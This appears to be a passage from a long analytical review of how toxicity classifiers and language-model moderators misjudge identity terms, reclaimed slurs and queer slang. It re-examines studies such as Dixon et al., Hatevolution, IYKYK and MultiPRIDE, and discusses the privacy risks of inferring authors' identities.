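They also asked whether the word was part of a formal diagnosis or of everyday language. Twelve annotators then applied the scheme to 120 excerpts, most of which contained "cripple", "demented", "abnormal" or "blind". "Cripple" and "demented" received markedly more negative labels than the other two.

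The second point on the scale is an improvement because it lets annotators label words like "homosexual" in a paper from 1950. But the scale mixes two questions. The first two points differ only in whether the word is acceptable now, while the other three mainly concern how the writer used it then. Recording the two separately would be clearer. Annotators could then mark "cripple" in a hospital report from 1910 as neutral for its time and offensive today. A developer could use the first label to teach a model what the report meant and the second to keep the word out of the model's own answers.

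## Why toxicity detectors misjudge identity terms

Toxicity classifiers can misjudge identity terms in two ways. A classifier may treat a group's name as a sign of abuse because many of the abusive comments in its training data contain it. It may also keep scoring a word as it did when it was trained, even though the word's meaning or standing has since changed. Researchers have clearly demonstrated the first problem, but the evidence that changes of meaning cause errors is weaker than published results suggest.

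### How "gay" came to count as abuse

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier they had trained at Jigsaw, a Google company, on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. People had labelled each comment toxic or not. The classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments.

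A naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest kinds, shows what such counts do. It gives every word a weight and adds up the weights in a comment:

weight = ln [P(word | toxic) / P(word | harmless)]

A word that is equally common in toxic and harmless comments has a weight of 0, and a positive weight makes a comment look more toxic. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training data has the same share, "gay" appeared in 0.23 percent of the harmless comments ((0.005 − 0.096 × 0.03) / 0.904). It was therefore about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, which gives it a weight of 2.55.

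The classifier's score starts at ln(0.096/0.904), or −2.24, because most comments are harmless. If the other words in "I am a gay man" have weights near 0, the total is 0.31, which corresponds to a 58 percent probability that the comment is toxic. Without "gay", the probability would be about 10 percent. A website that hid every comment scoring above 50 percent would hide this one.

The same calculation for other words gives these results:

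| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Toxic share of comments with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% | 2.5 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% | 2.2 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% | 1.8 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% | 1.1 |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% | 0.8 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | −0.4 |
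| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% | −1.2 |

The figures for rare words are rough. For "bisexual", 0.01 percent of the toxic comments is about one comment.

"Gay", which style guides recommend, has a higher weight than "homosexual", which they advise against, probably because people who wanted to insult someone on Wikipedia used the everyday word. A classifier can therefore learn to associate a name with toxicity even when the name has not undergone pejoration among the people who use it respectfully.

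The weight accurately summarizes the training data, in which most comments containing "gay" were toxic. But it is misleading when the classifier scores comments by other people, such as gay people describing themselves. Dixon and colleagues used a neural network, which can take the surrounding words into account. However, its training data included only about 640 comments with "gay", about 370 of them toxic. So few harmless examples provided little training signal for distinguishing insults from self-descriptions.

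### Adding harmless examples

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected words until each word was no more common in toxic text than in text overall. They took the passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. To check this, they had 1,000 passages labelled, and 99.5 percent were harmless. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

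They added 4,620 passages in all. By the counts above, about 3,200 would be needed for "gay" alone, to lower the toxic share of texts containing it from 58 to 9.6 percent and its naive Bayes weight to 0.

To measure the effect, the researchers inserted identity terms into short made-up sentences, half of them toxic. For each term, they took the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the differences. Adding the chosen passages cut the total by 29 percent, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not the extra text. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

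However, more than two-thirds of the unevenness remained. One possible reason is that encyclopedia articles rarely contain sentences such as "I am a gay man", so the new examples differed from the comments the classifier was getting wrong. The method also requires developers to know in advance which words the classifier misjudges, and Dixon and colleagues hoped that later work would remove this step.

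### How detectors did in 2025 and 2026

Current language models learn from far more text than that classifier did, and the best of them have largely overcome this problem, at least on short test sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports September 2026 tests of four commercial models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Tencent and MiniMax, on HateCheck, a public collection of 3,728 short hateful and harmless texts. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) of at least 0.953. Even if all of the weakest model's errors had been false positives, it would have flagged only about 9 percent of the harmless texts.

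The models appeared to flag harmless texts about some groups more than others, but most of these differences disappeared when Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group's name. The main cause was reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups, and no longer the names themselves. However, HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen it in training.

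Some models made the opposite mistake and missed hateful sentences about women. When hateful sentences differed only in the group they named, Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed the version about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the versions about the other six groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. When asked for reasons, the models often described a hostile remark about "women like you" as dislike of one individual, but called the same remark about trans people an attack on a group. These reasons may not be what produced the models' answers. Adding a definition of hate speech that explicitly covered sex did not close the gap.

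Older and smaller models do much worse. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmless, from seven safety benchmarks. The false positive rate ranged from 6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to 85 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, even flagged a harmless sentence in which someone comes out. A detector also has to catch harmful texts. GPT-4.1 mini missed a quarter of them, and OLMo 2 7B, which flagged only 10 percent of the harmless texts, missed 54 percent. Models built specifically for moderation raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but several missed more harm of kinds they were not designed to detect.

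Hu's figures cover all kinds of harmless text, including requests for information and descriptions of everyday actions, so they do not measure how often the models misjudge identity terms.

Newer models can also rely too much on a single word that has nothing to do with identity. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged harmless forum comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than harmless comments without it. Like "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, "you" is a real clue to abuse, because insults often address someone directly, but it is a weak one. The effect did not appear in a set of dialogues where most harmless turns also addressed the other person.

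### When a word changes after training

A naive Bayes weight reflects how people used a word when the training data were written. Suppose a classifier is trained on comments from 2010, in which "snowflake" is equally common in toxic and harmless comments, so its weight is 0. If the word later becomes ten times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, its weight should be ln(10), or about 2.3, but the classifier still uses 0 and misses some of the insults. Amelioration would cause the opposite error, with the classifier still flagging a word that people now use respectfully.

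Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, looked for this kind of ageing in 20 language models and moderation tools. One of their examples is "gammon", a word for a kind of ham, which became a British political insult. They had each model classify 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as "respectful" or "toxic", then calculated the F1 score for each year. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most other models also got worse on hateful posts and better on harmless ones.

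The researchers suggest that the models relied on older associations, for which they had seen more evidence, and failed to recognise newer ones. The models' training cutoffs do not explain the decline, however. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, more than a year after the last post, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's largest drop was between 2017 and 2018, well before its data ended in September 2021. The models could still have seen too few examples of recent usage, so the researchers' explanation remains possible.

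### The falling share of attacks

F1 can fall even if a classifier becomes no worse at its task, because it depends on how many of the posts are hateful:

F1 = 2sr / [s(1 + r) + (1 − s)f]

Here *s* is the share of hateful posts, *r* is recall, and *f* is the false positive rate. When hateful posts become rarer, the classifier correctly flags fewer posts and wrongly flags more, so its precision falls, which lowers F1.

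The share of hateful posts fell in a collection of 15,000 comments described by Haber, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) in *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data*. Attacks made up 51.9 percent of the comments from 2017 and 38.7 percent of those from 2022.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues used only the 3,000 comments set aside for testing and did not publish yearly shares for these, but one of their results reveals them. The smallest version of Google's FLAN-T5 never answered "toxic". For a model that calls every post harmless, the F1 on harmless posts depends only on the share of hateful ones:

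F1 on harmless posts = 2(1 − s) / (2 − s)

The model's score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, although it gave the same answer to every post. This implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50 percent to 29 percent.

With these shares, GPT-4o's two F1 scores for 2017 imply that it flagged about 81 percent of the hateful posts and about 31 percent of the harmless ones. The last column below shows what its F1 on hateful posts would have been if these rates had stayed the same.

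| Year | Attacks in the full collection | Attacks in the test posts (implied) | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | F1 with the 2017 error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 52% | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 47% | 38% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | 41% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2020 | 42% | 32% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 2021 | 40% | 30% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 39% | 29% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The changing share of attacks thus accounts for about four-fifths of the fall. The rest does not fit the researchers' explanation well. If GPT-4o had failed to recognise new insults, its recall should have dropped, but the recall implied by its 2022 scores is still about 81 percent. Its false positive rate seems to have risen from 31 to 36 percent, but this could easily be due to chance, since probably only about 140 of the test posts were from 2017.

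The posts are also poorly suited to detecting changes in English words. Haber and colleagues had filtered out English comments, and only 37 of the 3,000 test posts were originally in English. Most were in Indonesian and were translated into English with Google Translate. A translation program may use the same English word for an Indonesian insult from 2017 and one from 2022, so a change like that of "gammon" would probably not show up.

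Identity terms probably also played a small part, because the labels recorded "online attacks" of any kind, and 679 of the 945 attacks in the test posts were on individuals and 81 on social groups. The labels were also uncertain, since all three annotators agreed on only 49.4 percent of the comments in the full collection.

### New words and fixed benchmarks

In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage or an existing word used in a new sense, without changing the sentence's meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict more than 10 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9.4 percent of the time. A model that understood the new words perfectly should never change its verdict. But the researchers did not test how often ordinary synonyms changed the verdicts, so some of the changes may be due to general instability.

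Existing words with new senses, the kind closest to pejoration, caused slightly fewer changes on average (5.3 percent) than newly coined words (6.4 to 6.5 percent).

The study also tested whether models that do well on a fixed benchmark do well on dated posts. It compared the models' rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The study reports weak negative correlations, from −0.15 to −0.28, between rankings on four fixed benchmarks and rankings on the dated Reddit posts. All four 90 percent confidence intervals include zero, so these figures do not show that models with better benchmark scores do worse on dated posts.

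The reported correlations also do not match the published scores. Ranking the 20 models by their average scores on the dated posts and on HateCheck gives a correlation of 0.70, and the other three benchmarks give 0.66 to 0.75. Either the researchers ranked the models on something other than these averages, or they made a mistake. On the published scores, models that did well on fixed benchmarks usually did well on the dated posts too.

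One exception is a version of RoBERTa trained on four rounds of deliberately difficult examples. It scored 0.95 on HateCheck, far above GPT-4o's 0.74, but only 0.59 on the dated posts, where GPT-4o scored 0.71. A model can therefore score misleadingly well on a benchmark that resembles its training examples. This is a good reason to test detectors on real posts, but it is not evidence that detectors become less accurate over time.

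### Earlier evidence that training data age

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) tested ageing more directly in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, though their models are now several generations old. They trained classifiers on the earliest 70 percent of a dataset and tested them on the latest 15 percent, then repeated the experiment with a random split. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in both cases, which avoids the problem with the *Hatevolution* scores.

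RoBERTa's macro F1 on English tweets covering almost three years, from 2013 to 2016, was 16.93 points lower when the data was split by date than when it was split at random. On tweets collected over ten days in 2017, it was only 0.5 points lower. Splitting the older dataset by date also reduced recall on abusive tweets from 84 to 40 percent for a version of RoBERTa already trained on other hate speech data. The classifier mostly failed by missing abuse rather than by flagging harmless tweets.

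However, the main cause was the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. Many of the later abusive tweets attacked its contestants, whose names hardly appeared in the earlier tweets. The words in these tweets had kept their meanings, but the classifier had not learned that a tweet about "Kat" might be sexist. When Jin and colleagues removed words tied to particular topics, the gap for the hate speech version of RoBERTa shrank from 12.9 to 9.7 points.

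The choice of topics mattered more than the length of time. A Chinese dataset covering eight years showed a drop of only 0.7 points, perhaps because its makers had searched for general words about gender instead of particular events. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they examined changes in topic, not broader changes in language.

They also describe a 2022 study by Barbara McGillivray's group that examines something closer to pejoration. The group listed words that had gained or lost an offensive meaning between 2019 and 2020, and found that this information could improve detection without a large new set of labelled examples. This suggests that changes of meaning affect classifiers, but it doesn't show how much of the classifiers' decline over time those changes explain. To find out, researchers could collect original English posts that use a word such as "snowflake" in its old or new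 sense, keeping the share of insults the same for each year. They could then compare a classifier's recall before and after the change.

### Deciding what a word means first

If a word has both a harmless and an insulting sense, a classifier can try to identify the sense before it judges the whole text. Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024), in *PejorativITy*, did this for misogyny in Italian tweets. They chose 24 words with a neutral main sense that people also use to insult women, such as "balena", which means "whale" but can also mean a fat woman. They collected 50 tweets for each word, 1,200 in all, and had them labelled both for the sense of the word and for misogyny. Their method works like this:

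1. A first model reads the tweet and decides whether the word is pejorative there.
2. A program adds this verdict to the end of the tweet, or replaces the word with one that has only the relevant sense. "Balena" becomes "cetaceo" (cetacean) if it is neutral and "grassa" (fat) if it is pejorative.
3. A second model reads the altered tweet and decides whether it is misogynous.

Without the extra step, the macro F1 for misogyny was 0.68. Adding the verdict raised it to 0.75, and replacing the word raised it to 0.77. When a human annotator supplied the senses instead of the first model, replacement raised it to 0.87, so a better first step would help further. False positives fell from 25 to 16 when the program added the verdict, and to 21 when it replaced the word.

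These figures come from only 96 test tweets, so the best reduction in false positives is nine tweets. A single annotator labelled most of the data, and in a pilot, annotators often disagreed about which uses were pejorative. Men tended not to see compliments that sexually objectified women as pejorative.

The gains were also smaller on two existing benchmarks of 1,000 test tweets each. Adding the verdict raised macro F1 by 3 to 4 points for tweets that contained one of the 24 words, but these tweets made up only 3 percent of one benchmark and 19 percent of the other. Over all tweets, the score rose by 1 point on one benchmark and not at all on the other. Replacing the word did not help on either benchmark. Some replacements are wrong, such as "aspra" for "acida" (sour) in a phrase like "sour cream".

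Mistakes in the first step can also cause mistakes in the second. In one tweet mocking a fat woman in shorts, the first model classified "balena" as neutral, and the second then missed the misogyny, which it had detected without the first step. Quoted insults also caused errors, because a tweet may contain a pejorative word only to condemn someone else for using it.

The method still goes out of date unless someone notices when a word acquires an insulting sense, adds it to the list and labels new examples, though this is less work than relabelling an entire dataset. A large current model might distinguish the senses without a separate step, but Muti and colleagues tested only small open models from 2023. The best of these, Mistral 7B, often recognised neutral senses but sometimes invented meanings, and once explained an insult for an ugly woman as "beautiful".

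Identity terms are harder for this method than animal names. The 24 words include "lesbica" (lesbian), which, like "homosexual", names the same people whether the use is pejorative or neutral. The first model therefore has to detect the writer's attitude, which is much of what the misogyny classifier was supposed to do. Training still made some difference. Before training, the model's embedding of "lesbica" had a cosine similarity of 0.32 to the word for "disgusting" in both pejorative and neutral tweets. Afterwards, the similarity was 0.30 in pejorative tweets and 0.18 in neutral ones.

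## Reclaimed words in automated moderation

A reclaimed slur is harder to moderate than an identity term such as "lesbian", because the same sentence can be an insult from one person and a friendly greeting from another. Such a slur usually keeps its hostile use alongside the new one. By contrast, Bianchi (2024), in *Call me by my name*, gives the party names "Tory" and "Whig" as examples of former insults that no longer offend anyone.

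"Queer", for example, had several uses at once, according to a 2004 history of the word by the linguist Robin Brontsema, which Jusińska (2021) draws on in *Slur Reclamation*. Some activists used it to reject fixed categories such as "gay" and "lesbian". Television programmes used it as a fashionable synonym for "gay", other people used it as an umbrella term, and hostile speakers continued to use it as an insult.

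Reclamation greatly weakens a slur's negative force but does not remove it, according to *Don't you know that you're toxic?*, a conference abstract about how people process reclaimed slurs as they take in a sentence.

### Irony or a new meaning

The philosopher Claudia Bianchi proposed in 2014 that reclaimed uses of slurs are echoic, meaning that a speaker echoes what hostile people say and shows, by tone or context, that they reject it. Someone standing in the rain does the same when they repeat a forecaster's promise of "lovely weather". In Bianchi's example, a gay man named Al tells a gay friend that he is sure their new colleague Tom is gay, using an anti-gay slur to say so. Al is asserting that Tom is gay and also mocking the idea that gay people deserve contempt. The mockery works only because the word still expresses that contempt.

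This explains why outsiders usually cannot use the word in the same way. Listeners have to recognise that the speaker rejects the contempt, and the fact that Al is gay is strong evidence that he does. A heterosexual colleague might reject it just as firmly, but anyone who overheard him could mistake the remark for an insult.

Another philosopher, Robin Jeshion, thinks that a reclaimed slur acquires a second conventional meaning. A few speakers use the word in a new way, others imitate them, and eventually the new use has rules of its own. The old meaning may survive or disappear. As Jusińska explains, Jeshion distinguishes two forms of this process:

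- In pride reclamation, members of the group sincerely and publicly present the word as a good name for themselves, as they did with "queer". Outsiders may then use it too.
- In insular reclamation, members use the word among themselves to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, as some Black Americans do with the n-word. They do not offer it to outsiders as a name for the group.

The irony account does not fit pride reclamation well, because someone who writes "I'm queer" on a form is not mocking anybody. The second-meaning account does not by itself explain why outsiders may not use the reclaimed sense, since anyone can use both senses of "snowflake". Jeshion explains this restriction by arguing that insular uses express a shared experience of discrimination, which an outsider has not had.

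Jusińska argues that the accounts are compatible, because a word can acquire its new meaning through echoic uses. Bianchi accepts much of this and says that "gay" and "queer" have completed the process and are no longer echoic.

A moderation system can learn the accepted sense of a word reclaimed through pride, such as "queer", from the surrounding words without knowing who wrote them, but that context may not be enough for a word whose reclamation is insular.

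### Disagreement within the communities

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether members of a community agree on the correct reading of a slur it has reclaimed, as they might if that reading depends on the community's rules. The study used 300 short English texts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, "bitch", and a slur for gay men that the researchers call the f-word. The researchers recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI research, and each annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word they annotated. Six annotated the n-word, six the f-word and nine "bitch".

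The annotators judged whether each use was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the group, and whether it was derogatory, with no assumption about the author. They also recorded the slur's target and context, and whether they would want a moderation model to report the text as hate speech if the author was a member of the group and if the author was an outsider.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, unlike Cohen's kappa, can handle more than two annotators and missing answers:

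alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

| Question | F-word | "Bitch" | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride, insular or no reclamation? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Reclaimed or not? (both kinds merged) | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Aimed at whom? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Report it, if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it, if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

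Researchers usually regard agreement of 0.80 as high, and no value here exceeds 0.33. Some of the disagreement came from missing context. Two people gave opposite labels to a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé. In other texts, the f-slur meant a cigarette and "bitch" meant a dog, so questions about reclamation made little sense.

Other differences were personal. In an interview, a trans annotator said they did not reclaim the f-word because they thought of it as belonging to gay men. An annotator of the n-word associated the spelling ending in "-er" more strongly with malice than the other common spelling.

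The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word probably does not mean that the annotators disagreed much. They may largely have agreed that outsiders' uses of the word are hate speech. When nearly all answers are the same, chance would produce very little disagreement, so a few stray answers can push alpha to zero or below. If 95 percent of answers are "yes", for example, the expected disagreement is only 9.5 percent.

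The comparison with Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, supports this reading. For each text, Chance and colleagues took the share of annotators who would report it and subtracted Perspective's score for attacks on identity, which also runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the average size of this difference.

| Word | If the author is a member | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
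| "Bitch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Perspective gave every text containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40. Its scores were therefore close to what the annotators wanted for texts by outsiders, but far from what they wanted for texts by Black authors. One text that it scored much too high paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

The 300 texts are not a fair sample of ordinary posts. The researchers chose them from the extremes of another toxicity classifier's scores, and 141 came from Dynahate, a collection people wrote to trick hate speech classifiers. Many of the texts therefore don't show anyone sincerely using the word, either as a slur or in a reclaimed sense.

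### The end of Perspective and its possible successors

Many studies of toxicity have relied on Perspective, which its provider is phasing out. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, call the service "deprecated" and refer to its "expected sunset". Once it closes, researchers will be unable to rerun experiments such as the one above.

Platforms are turning to language models instead. Developers give many of these models a written policy to interpret for each post. Chance and Chang tested eight such systems, four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, on the 300 IYKYK texts, with Perspective for comparison. The general-purpose models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of Llama trained on user conversations. The moderation systems were OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard.

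Across all 300 texts, the systems' agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa. Agreement was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3.1 scored above zero, at 0.04. Moderation systems as a group did no better than general-purpose models. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with extra instructions.

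WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. Its developers designed it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so it may be unsuited to social media posts. Llama Guard 3 has a more relevant policy, which forbids content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" for characteristics such as race. A friendly use of a slur should not break that rule, but the model often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word as hate. Omni-Moderation gave many reclaimed uses high scores for hate or harassment and many derogatory uses of "bitch" scores near zero.

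### Adding a rule about reclaimed language

ShieldGemma takes a policy and a post as input and estimates the probability that the post violates the policy. After Chance and Chang added a statement to the hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement of any system tested.

Most of this improvement came from a general drop in ShieldGemma's scores. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, and the model treated anything below 0.5 as reclaimed. A program that called every text reclaimed would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma could therefore raise its F1 just by flagging less, at the risk of missing more real abuse.

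The general-purpose models received a longer prompt with definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory". This raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for the two Llama models. The models' explanations repeated the wording of the definitions whichever label the models chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, even became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change models' justifications more than their decisions.

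The longer prompt, unlike the short one, also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had assumed this when they judged whether a use was reclaimed, so with the short prompt the models were answering a different question from the annotators. Some of GPT-4o's improvement may come from removing that mismatch. The assumption makes a large difference. When annotators assumed nothing about the author, they called the use derogatory in 58.5 percent of their answers.

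### How far to trust the low scores

The six annotators' agreement on whether a use of the n-word was reclaimed was −0.03, no better than chance. Their majority vote is therefore a poor standard, and a system that fails to match it has not clearly misread anything. The results for the n-word give little support to Chance and Chang's conclusion that the systems fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities, though Perspective's uniformly high scores for that word are some evidence for it.

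Chance and Chang also counted a text as derogatory whenever the annotators had not called it reclaimed, which would include a text about smoking cigarettes. Some systems do not answer the question directly, so Chance and Chang had to translate their output. They counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", so a friendly use of a slur in a post that was unsafe for some other reason would count as an error. The results for Omni-Moderation are also hard to interpret, because the study says the service returns scores yet reports written explanations from it.

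With 100 texts per slur, a kappa near zero has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so small differences between systems on any one word could be sampling error. WildGuard's failure is too extreme for sampling error to explain.

The models also all date from 2024 or earlier, and the best current models are several generations ahead. In September 2026 tests by Wang and Song, four newer commercial models classified most short test sentences correctly, which suggests that overall performance has improved a great deal. But reclaimed slurs were a main source of the remaining false positives in those tests too. Running current models on the IYKYK texts would show how much of the problem remains, if the researchers told the models what to assume about the author.

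### MultiPRIDE

A larger test, the MultiPRIDE competition, covered three languages. It was part of EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology held in Bari in February. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset of 4,983 social media posts from 2020 to 2022 that contained LGBTQ+ terms. Five annotators read each post and judged whether it used those terms in a reclaimed way. Nineteen teams then trained systems on 60 percent of the posts and tested them on the rest.

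The organisers ranked the systems by macro F1 across two categories, reclaimed and not reclaimed. The table also includes the score a program would get by labelling every post "not reclaimed", based on the proportions in the full dataset.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed posts | 346 | 221 | 147 |
| Annotator agreement (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
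| Macro F1, always "not reclaimed" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Macro F1, organisers' own system | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Macro F1, best entry | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The Italian scores were impressive, but a system could do well by memorising words, because the choice of word often indicated whether a post was reclaimed. In the Italian test set, "trans" appeared in 451 posts that were not reclaimed and 5 that were, while some spellings of a common anti-gay slur appeared only in reclaimed posts. The organisers had also searched for posts with words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which made the reclaimed posts easier to recognise than they would be elsewhere. A simple statistical classifier, not a large language model, won the Spanish task.

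The English result is worse than 0.64 suggests. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.62 for its English system, close to the best. But the system found only 32 percent of the reclaimed posts, and 70 percent of the posts it labeled as reclaimed were not. Its F1 for reclaimed posts was 0.31, which the macro score obscures because the other posts were much more numerous.

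Some of the English labels are also debatable. In one post labelled as reclaimed, the writer jokes about using an anti-trans slur only when working on cars, where it is short for "transmission", and calls trans people "too fabulous" for abbreviations. The post is friendly, but the writer isn't reclaiming the word as a name.

The best English entry used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from late 2025, with a database of reclaimed terms. The same team's system scored 0.79 in Italian, below the organisers' much smaller model. Nobody entered the strongest models of late 2026, so these results are little evidence of how those models would perform.

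A moderation system that removed every post in the "not reclaimed" category would remove a great deal of harmless text, because most posts with "trans" or "gay" presumably used those words in their ordinary sense.

### Slang mistaken for abuse

Moderation systems can also misjudge friendly language that contains no slur. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,405 harmless examples of English queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles, covering more than 500 terms. One of the researchers labelled most of them, and volunteers checked a sample of about 12 percent.

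The researchers then ran two toxicity classifiers on the examples. A classifier used to filter Dolma, a pretraining corpus, flagged 7.81 percent as toxic. A version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of subtle hate speech, flagged 31.16 percent. Examples with reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but those with expressions such as "throw shade" (to insult someone indirectly) could score as high. Many of these expressions come from drag culture, particularly from Black and Latino communities.

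The Dolma classifier had fewer false positives than HateBERT because it flagged less of everything, not because it was better at recognising friendly language. On a separate set of 790 examples, half of them harmful, it caught only 29 percent of the harmful ones, while HateBERT caught 80 percent. ShieldGemma similarly flagged less of everything after the change to its policy.

### Whether a system should know who is writing

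In Bianchi's account, the speaker's membership of the group reassures listeners, and the IYKYK annotators often changed their minds about reporting a post when they imagined a different author. An obvious remedy would be to give the system information about the author's identity.

MultiPRIDE tested a modest version of this by letting teams also use the short biographies on authors' profiles for Italian and Spanish. Of the 24 systems scored both with and without biographies, including the organisers' own, 15 did worse with them. The largest improvement was 0.03 and the largest drop was 0.15. With biographies, the best Italian score hardly changed, at 0.90, and the best Spanish score fell from 0.78 to 0.74. Two teams blamed uninformative biographies, such as "Music lover". Identity may still be relevant, but the result shows that biographies are a poor source of information about it.

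Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, went further and tried to infer whether each post's author belonged to, or sided with, the LGBTQ+ community. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 judge this from the post and the author's biography, then trained another model to reproduce its judgements, which it did with 75 percent accuracy in Italian and 79 percent in Spanish. They combined this model with one that detects reclaimed slurs. The combination scored slightly lower than a single model not trained on these judgements, though the difference could be due to chance.

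An invented example shows why an unreliable guess about a writer's group membership helps so little. Suppose members of a group write 60 of 100 posts containing a slur, 54 of them friendly, and outsiders write the other 40, 6 of them friendly. A system keeps the members' posts and removes the outsiders' posts.

| What the system knows about the author | Friendly posts removed | Hostile posts kept | Total errors |
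|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it keeps every post | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| A guess that is right 75% of the time | 18 | 13 | 31 |
| The author's actual identity | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Guessing whether an author belongs to the group removes only about a third of the errors that knowing would remove, and the system would be wrong about 25 of the 100 authors. People are also unreliable at this. When volunteers and the main annotator of the slang examples judged whether an author belonged to the group, their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

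If a platform could reliably guess which users are gay, it would hold a list that an employer, a family or a government could misuse, and many of those users may have told nobody. Tedeschini and Fasulo state that their model is not a tool for identifying anyone's LGBTQ+ identity, but the same technique could be used for that. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting writers' identity to improve hate speech detection, because it supports surveillance. Asking users to declare their identity would avoid the guessing, but it would pressure people to come out to keep their posts, and hostile users could lie.

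Knowing the author's identity for certain would not settle every case, because members of a group sometimes use its slurs to insult one another. The IYKYK annotators tended to treat derogatory posts alike whoever had written them. This suggests a partial way around the dilemma. A system could first check a post containing a slur for contempt towards a person or group, which does not require knowing who wrote it, and leave the post up if it finds none. The annotators also agreed more about whether a use was derogatory than about whether it was reclaimed, though their agreement was still low. The system would still leave up some uses by outsiders that members of the group would want removed.

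Chance and Chang recommend that human reviewers handle posts whose meaning depends on the speaker and that the affected communities help write the policy. A reviewer who can see the whole conversation has more context than the IYKYK annotators had, although reviewers will still disagree. Platforms can also let users choose which words they see. However, a single switch for the n-word would hide friendly uses along with hostile ones, as a participant in an earlier study objected on behalf of Black users.

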